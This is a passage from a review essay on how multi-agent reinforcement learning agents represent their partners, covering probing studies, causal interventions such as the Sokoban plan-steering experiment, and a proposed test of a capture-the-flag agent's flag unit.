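which means that it repeated an action for kᵢ steps and then moved on to the next. The starting value φᵢ was random in every episode, so the learners could not agree on it in advance and had to work out from their observations where each partner was in its cycle. Recurrent agents learned to do this. Agents without memory did worse, and blind agents failed. Actions now depended much more on what the agents had seen and on their hidden states.

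This fits the results from Overcooked. The cooks' partners didn't learn, so they could not adapt to the agent, and their speeds changed from game to game. Both studies suggest that recurrent networks can infer facts about a partner but learn to do so only if the game gives them no easier way to succeed. These facts can be very simple, such as the partner's position in a repeating cycle, which indicates what the partner will do next but is not an intention.

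Agents can often do well at popular test games for cooperation without keeping track of their partners. Tessera and colleagues found that agents without memory did about as well as recurrent ones at Hanabi, a card game in which players give each other hints about cards they can't see themselves. Agents without memory did better than recurrent ones in a set of tasks where several agents each control part of a robot's body. Memory clearly helped in a combat game with random starting positions. A high score in a cooperative game is therefore poor evidence that agents keep track of their partners over time, unless researchers have checked how well agents do without memory or observations.

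### When it pays to find out about a partner

Evidence from competitive settings points to the same conditions. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each agent played half of its games against another learner and half against a programmed opponent. The programmed opponent cooperated according to five random probabilities, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Agents were not told which kind of opponent they faced.

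The agents learned to identify an opponent's strategy from its moves and adapt to it within a game. When two learners met, they ended up cooperating. Cooperation collapsed if Weis and colleagues told agents at the start who their opponent was, or trained them only against another learner, because the agents then had no reason to work out an opponent's strategy from its behaviour. The researchers didn't probe the networks, so this behavioural evidence shows that the agents respond to differences between opponents, but not how their networks represent those differences.

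Agents also have reason to track a partner if their reward depends on when the partner acts. In *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied recurrent agents that had to act within a short time of each other. They found information about the partner in these agents, which learned to wait while their partner was still far away.

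Influence over a partner may also matter because an agent's choices determine what it sees. A cook that always leaves its partner on ingredients never learns how fast that partner can serve. In *Epistemic Social Learning*, Shukla, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) prove that, because of this limit, a model of other agents can predict their behaviour better than another model does, yet lead to worse decisions once that behaviour changes. They construct a case where this happens. Two kinds of opponent can respond in the same way to everything an agent currently does, so a model that treats them as one is just as accurate until the agent needs to tell them apart. A probe trained on ordinary games could also miss this failure.

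*ConventionPlay* (2026) uses this idea to train better partners. Some partners in its training population know only one convention, while others can adapt to several. An agent has to test what its partner can do and then steer it towards the best convention they can both follow. Agents trained this way did better than agents trained with earlier methods when paired with partners that could follow more than one convention.

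### Newer agents with built-in concepts or predictions

Recent work relies less on reward alone to teach agents about each other. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, built readable concepts into agents that fight as a team in the strategy game StarCraft. Each agent summarises its history in a small set of concepts and uses only these to estimate the value of its actions. The researchers measured which parts of the observation each concept helps to reconstruct, and found that different concepts corresponded to specific allies or enemies.

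The design also produces a score for how much each agent depends on each teammate. In one recorded battle, an agent's scores for its two teammates were almost equal at first, at 0.502 and 0.498. When one teammate went after an enemy, the agent's score for that teammate rose to 0.541, even though the other teammate was closer. This is a small shift in a single example. The concepts are tied to things an agent observes, such as an enemy's state, and Sun and colleagues didn't test whether any concept represents what a teammate is trying to do.

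Other researchers add a training goal that requires prediction. *SkyNet* (2026) used linear probes to estimate the total value of an opponent's hidden cards from the internal representations of agents that play a card game. For an agent without extra training goals, the probe did no better than always guessing the average. When extra goals encouraged the network to predict more about the game, a probe on one of its internal representations explained 17% of the variation. Reward had not led the ordinary agent to keep this information in a form that a linear probe could read, even though the value of the opponent's cards affects who wins.

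Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, first trained agents by self-play in Overcooked kitchens that a program generated, and saved each agent at an early, middle and late stage of training. They then trained a new agent to cook with all of these saved versions in changing kitchens and to predict the kitchen's next state, which depends partly on what the partner does.

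Training in varied kitchens did not by itself prevent agents from forming conventions. In a simpler game, where two agents must meet at one of two goals, self-play agents trained on many layouts handled new goal positions well but did worse with unfamiliar partners. When both the partner and the positions were new, they scored about half as much as agents that had also trained with varied partners.

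Zhang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict from a new cook's internal state whether its partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training. In the agent they present as an example, accuracy was above chance throughout the game and improved as it went on. The classifier read the state at each step separately, so unlike in the earlier Overcooked study, averaging cannot explain the improvement. A partner's skill also becomes easier to infer from the kitchen over time, since a poor partner leaves more pots empty. But that should have helped with a self-play agent too, and the classifier found no such signal there. The self-play agent lacked both varied partners and the prediction goal, so the comparison doesn't show which of them made the difference.

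The classifier, though trained only on artificial partners, also worked to some extent with human ones. Zhang and colleagues had 73 people play with the agents and applied the classifier to the agents' internal states. On average, the people it placed in the "late" group reported the most experience with Overcooked, although the relationship was loose.

They also tested whether the agents treat partners differently in the same situation, which is the comparison that would have shown whether the FTW agent merely reacted to its teammate. They collected kitchen states s that an agent had reached more than ten times with partners from each training stage z, and computed

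I(s) = ⅓ Σ_z KL(π(a | s, z) ‖ π̄(a | s)),

where π(a | s, z) is how often the agent chose each action a in that state with partners from stage z, and π̄(a | s) is the average over the three stages. The result is zero if the agent acts the same way with everyone. In all five kitchens and for every agent, it was higher than when the researchers shuffled the partners' labels.

In one of these states, the agent is holding an onion, one pot needs one more onion and a closer pot needs two. If its partner is well trained, the agent usually puts its onion in the closer pot, which the partner can then fill, but if the partner is poorly trained, it tends to walk to the farther pot and complete that soup itself. The agent may have estimated the partner's skill over the whole game, or it may be reacting to something the partner just did, such as wandering away from the pots. Comparing cases in which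 the partner's last few moves match, as well as the state of the kitchen, would help distinguish these explanations. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state captures the partner's broad level of skill rather than what a particular partner intends to do next.

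## Testing whether an agent uses what can be decoded

In Overcooked, a cook's internal state and behaviour both reflected its partner's level of training, but this does not show that the internal state caused the behaviour. To test whether an agent uses a fact that can be decoded from its network, researchers have to change the network's representation of that fact and see whether the agent's actions change too.

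### A signal that nothing reads

Suppose a capture-the-flag agent has only two hidden units (the example is invented). Unit h₁ is 1 when the agent's own flag is at its base and 0 otherwise. Unit h₂ is 1 when the teammate has the opponents' flag and 0 otherwise. The agent can attack or defend, and it scores the two actions as

attack = 2h₁, defend = 1.

It then attacks with probability

P(attack) = e^attack / (e^attack + e^defend),

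which is 73% when its flag is at home and 27% when it isn't. A probe can read from h₂ whether the teammate has the flag, with an AUC of 100%. But h₂ appears in neither score, so researchers could set it to any value without changing what the agent does.

Checking whether the unit has connections to the output would not show whether the agent uses it, because their effects can cancel. If h₂ added 3 to both scores, the top and bottom of the fraction would grow by the same factor, and the probability would stay the same.

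The FTW agent's recurrent cores feed both its choice of action and its value function, which estimates future reward. A capture is more likely when a teammate has the flag, so this information improves the value estimate even when it doesn't change the best action. Training could therefore produce a unit that perfectly tracks whether a teammate has the flag but has no effect on how the agent acts during a match.

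Whether an agent uses a fact also depends on the task. In the grid game of Jiang and colleagues, two agents move on either side of a barrier, and each receives the other's position. Removing the partner's position from the input did not affect performance when each agent could earn its reward alone, but it substantially reduced the number of successes when both had to reach their targets within two steps of each other.

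### When decodable information counts as knowledge

Researchers disagree about whether an unused signal such as h₂ represents anything, let alone amounts to knowledge. *Use and usability* (2026) describes a range of positions. The most permissive requires only that an internal state carry information about something. By that standard, activity in a network's hidden layers represents the network's input, and a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. Jaderberg and colleagues used a similar definition for the FTW agent, but also required that a linear probe be able to read the information.

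The best argument for the permissive view is that much knowledge is never used. Someone who has learned the capital of Mongolia may never act on it, but we would still say they know it. What an agent uses also depends on the rules it plays by. If a rule change made h₂ useful, training could adjust one output weight and the agent would start to act on it. A definition based on use would imply that the agent had only now learned about its teammate, although its hidden state carried the same information before. *Representation in large language models* (2025) similarly objects that tying representation to a particular task makes claims about what a system represents less general and so less useful as explanations. However, its own conditions for representation include an effect on behaviour.

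A good reply to the Mongolia example is that the person could use the fact at any time, by answering a question or booking a flight, whereas the invented agent cannot use h₂ until somebody retrains it.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets stricter criteria. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information for its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. The main argument for requiring use is that people attribute knowledge to explain behaviour. "The hider stayed behind the box because it knew where the seeker was" is an explanation only if the information made a difference to what the hider did. Without this requirement, even the image on the FTW agent's screen would count as knowledge of the players in view, because it carries information about them.

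Unlike a mere trace, a representation must be capable of being wrong. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) points out that information, in the sense of what can be learned from a thing's causal history, is always true, while a representation may be false. *What does it mean to represent?* (2022) adds that a representation should be able to stand for something that is absent. Smoke indicates a fire, but it can't stand for one that isn't there. Suppose an FTW agent's teammate drops the flag out of the agent's sight, and the agent keeps waiting at the opponents' base for the next flag to appear. The natural explanation is that the agent wrongly takes its teammate to still be carrying the first flag.

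This last criterion is the most disputed. *Representation in large language models* leaves it out, on the grounds that misrepresentation explains nothing by itself. It is also unclear what makes a state wrong rather than just different from the facts. *What does it mean to represent?* observes that the state must be supposed to indicate something, which itself needs explaining. For animals, a common answer is that evolution gave the state a function. Training by reward could do the same for a network if a unit kept its connections because acting on it earned reward. On this account, a state has to be used before it can be wrong, which rules out h₂ because no action depends on it.

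The stricter view suits claims about teamwork better, because these claims are meant to explain why agents act as they do. It requires more evidence than a probe can provide.

### Changing the plans of a Sokoban player

The most complete test of whether an agent uses what can be decoded from it comes from Sokoban, a single-player game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small maze. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an agent that learned the game by reward had learned to plan, even though it has no built-in model of what its moves will do.

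Its network has three recurrent layers, each with 32 units for every square of the 8 × 8 board, and updates them three times before each move. Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan would consist of facts about individual squares. For each square, they asked from which direction the agent would next step onto it and in which direction it would next push a box off it. The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. The answer depends on what the agent does in the rest of the game, so the researchers recorded complete games and labelled them afterwards.

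Linear probes that read only the 32 units for a square did far better than probes that read the board around that square. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the square's units can already have gathered information from the rest of the board, while the board probes read only one square or a patch of nine. But when drawn as arrows on the board, the decoded answers mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues saw the paths grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and saw the agent replace a short, blocked route with a longer one. When they made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave its network 15 extra updates, the probes' predictions of its later moves improved.

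They then changed the plans. Each probe has a vector of weights w for each answer, and the researchers added this vector to the activations g of a chosen square:

g′ = g + w.

The researchers designed 25 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and 25 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Rotating and reflecting these gave 200 levels of each type. The agent normally took the short way. They added the "never" vector to squares on the short way and a direction vector where the long way began. The intervention counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long way. As a control, they repeated the procedure with random vectors of similar length.

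| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The probe vectors were much more successful in every case except the box's route in the first layer, where the gap was smaller. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan also switched to the long way. The ability to plan appeared alongside these representations during training. Over the first 50 million steps, the better the probes decoded the plan, the more additional levels the agent solved when it had time to think.

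The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely. For the agent's path in the third layer, the five random sets had an average success rate of 27.8%, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points. With that much spread, at least one set must have succeeded in more than two thirds of the levels. Testing only one random set could therefore have made the probe vectors look either no better than random ones or uniquely effective, depending on the set.

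Probing for a fact, changing the agent's representation of it and checking for one specific change in behaviour should also work in a team game, but a result as clean as the Sokoban one may be harder to get. The Sokoban agent sees the whole board, and its units are laid out like the board, so the researchers knew where to intervene. The levels offered exactly two sensible plans, and the probed facts concerned the agent's own future moves, which are closely tied to its actions. A fact about a teammate may matter in only a few situations, and even then many other things may influence what the agent does.

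### Interventions on what agents represent about each other

Researchers can make interventions easier by building agents that act through named concepts. In *Concept-Based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen, Jaques and colleagues (2022) trained agents that first estimate a set of concepts, such as where a teammate is and which way it faces, and then choose their actions from these estimates. They could then change one estimate and measure how much the team's performance fell. The agents performed as well as ordinary ones, and the interventions distinguished teams that had learned to coordinate from teams whose members acted independently. When agents coordinated, both relied heavily on the direction their teammate was facing.

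Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, also describes using the method on capture the flag with two players on each side. Changing one red player's concepts did harm only when they concerned the blue attacker or the red team's own flag, so Grupen identifies this player as a defender. The other red player interacted with both opponents and both flags and was strongly affected by interventions, which suggests that it was the attacker. This is direct evidence that the two players used different facts about others. But the designers chose the concepts and made the agents act through them, so the experiments can show which of these concepts an agent relies on, but not whether an agent like FTW, which had to form its own internal states, would use the same ones.

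*Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used a similar design and found that, in two-against-two games, intervening on every concept except the agent's strategy led to a lower win rate than intervening on only orientation and position. Concepts can depend on each other, so changing only some of them may create a combination that the agent cannot handle well.

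Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, intervened on agents without built-in concepts. They mainly studied mice, but also trained ten pairs of agents in a 10 × 10 grid. An explorer earned reward for visiting new squares, and a chaser for colliding with the explorer. Each agent could see only part of the grid and had a recurrent layer of 256 units. A classifier applied to this layer could detect collisions and tell whether the other agent was approaching or escaping. It could not decode the other agent's behaviour when the two agents' rewards were unrelated.

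The researchers then looked for activity that the two agents shared. If x and y are the hidden states of the chaser and the explorer, the method finds directions u and v, each of length 1, that maximise

covariance(u·x, v·y),

and then looks for further pairs of directions at right angles to the earlier ones. To test whether the chaser used this activity, they removed its top ten directions just before it chose an action:

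x′ = (I − PPᵀ)x,

where the columns of P are the ten directions and I leaves the state unchanged. The chaser collided with the explorer less often, kept it in view for less of the time and stayed further away from it. All three changes were statistically significant, though the study shows their sizes only in plots. Removing 25 random directions that accounted for a similar amount of activity had no significant effect.

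The chaser thus needed the shared activity to chase well, but that activity isn't the same as information about the explorer. Two agents that move around each other will have related hidden states partly because each tracks its own position. Removing ten directions may have damaged the chaser's record of its own position. The random directions control for the amount of activity but not for this damage. A better control would remove directions that matter for exploring the grid but not for chasing.

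Zhang and colleagues also measured how much of the explorer's behaviour was reflected in the part of the chaser's activity that the chaser's output weights read. This check is useful because it would have excluded the invented h₂. The amount grew during training, and chasers with a larger amount made more collisions.

Jiang and colleagues, from the same laboratory, came closer to testing a particular fact. In their cooperative agents, "proceed" units were active when both agents were near their targets, and "hold" units when the agent was near its target but its partner was far away. The researchers removed between 1 and 40 units of one type by setting them to zero. Removing "proceed" units cut the agents' attempts by 73%. Removing "hold" units hardly changed the number of attempts, but more of them failed because the partner wasn't ready. Removing random units had little effect, even when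 enough were removed to match the activity of the selected ones.

The "hold" units are the better evidence. Without them, the agents made the mistake one would expect if they had lost track of a distant partner. The 73% drop would also occur after removing a unit that only triggers an attempt, whatever that unit encoded about the partner. This agent receives its partner's coordinates at every step, so it doesn't need to remember where the partner went. The experiment is still the closest model for testing the FTW agent's flag units.

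### A test for "my teammate has the flag"

Researchers with access to an agent like FTW could test its "my teammate has the flag" unit as follows.

Researchers would first need a behaviour that normally depends on whether the agent's teammate is carrying the flag. Waiting at the opponents' base is a better choice than running there, because an agent may run there whenever it isn't carrying the flag itself. Waiting makes sense if the teammate is carrying the flag home, since a new one will soon appear at the base, but if the flag is stray somewhere in the maze, the agent should go and look for it.

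The game engine allows an exact comparison of the two cases. The researchers would save moments when the agent stands in the opponents' base and its teammate is carrying the flag out of sight. They would resume the game from each moment twice, once normally and once with the engine making the teammate drop the flag. Suppose the agent is still waiting five seconds later in 60% of the normal runs and 20% of the dropped-flag runs (all the results in this section are invented). Everything else was the same, so the agent must have used the flag's status. If no behaviour differed between the two versions, the agent would probably not be using the flag's status in these situations, however well a probe could decode it.

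Next, the researchers would force the unit on or off. "On" should mean its usual activation when the teammate has the flag, and "off" its usual activation when the flag is stray, since an extreme value could disturb the network for reasons unrelated to the flag. They would have to hold the unit there for all 75 steps of the five seconds, because the network recalculates its hidden state and would otherwise undo the change.

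The network could still get the true status from its other inputs, so the researchers would repeat every run with the flag display hidden and the reward input set to zero. A reward of zero is normal for the agent, but a blank display isn't, so they should check that the agent plays normally without the display while both flags are at their bases.

The effect of the unit can then be compared with the normal difference:

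effect = [P(wait | on) − P(wait | off)] / [P(wait | teammate has flag) − P(wait | flag stray)].

If the agent waits in 50% of runs with the unit forced on and 30% with it forced off, the effect is 20/40, or one half. The researchers would repeat this for 200 random units whose activity varies about as much as the flag unit's, moving each between its own usual high and low values. If the flag unit had a larger effect than all 200, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 201. They should also force the unit for "an opponent has my flag", which ought to affect defending more than waiting.

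| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The flag unit changes waiting as predicted, and random units rarely do | The agent uses the unit's signal to decide whether to wait |
| Random units change waiting just as much | The agent is sensitive to any disturbance |
| The flag unit matters only when the display is hidden | The unit serves as a memory, which current information overrides |
| Play gets worse, but waiting doesn't change as predicted | The unit does something else, or its forced value clashes with the rest of the hidden state |
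| Forcing the unit on works, but forcing it off doesn't | Another copy of the signal is enough to make the agent wait |
| Nothing changes | The agent doesn't use this unit, or backup copies hide its effect |

Backup copies can hide an effect in different ways. If the agent waits whenever either of two units is on, switching one off does nothing while the other stays on, but switching one on makes the agent wait for a stray flag. If it waits only when both are on, switching one off stops the waiting, but switching one on does nothing while the other stays off. If ten units contribute equally, each accounts for a tenth of the normal difference, or four percentage points. With 1,000 independent runs per condition, the standard error of a difference is about two points, so researchers could easily miss an effect that small.

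To look for copies, the researchers could force the flag unit off and train a new probe on the remaining units. If the fact is still decodable, they should change the whole pattern instead of one unit. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives a general reason, arguing that neural networks usually don't represent things with single neurons or even sets of neurons. The researchers could add the new probe's vector, as in Sokoban, or remove one direction after another until no linear probe can find the fact. If waiting then stopped depending on where the flag was, backup copies had been hiding the effect. Otherwise, the agent would have to be using the information in a form that linear probes miss.

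The most informative run would have the teammate drop the flag out of sight while the display is hidden. If the unit stayed on and the agent kept waiting, but left when the unit was forced off, the unit would meet all three criteria of the stricter view: it normally carries the information, the agent acts on it, and in this case it is wrong. By that standard the agent would know something about its teammate, but only that the teammate has the flag. It could act on this without expecting the teammate to go in any particular direction.

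The same test would be worth running on a copy of the agent saved after 45,000 training games, when the fact was decodable but no single unit encoded it. If changing the whole pattern affected waiting as much in that agent as in the fully trained one, the agent would have been using the fact before it had a dedicated unit.
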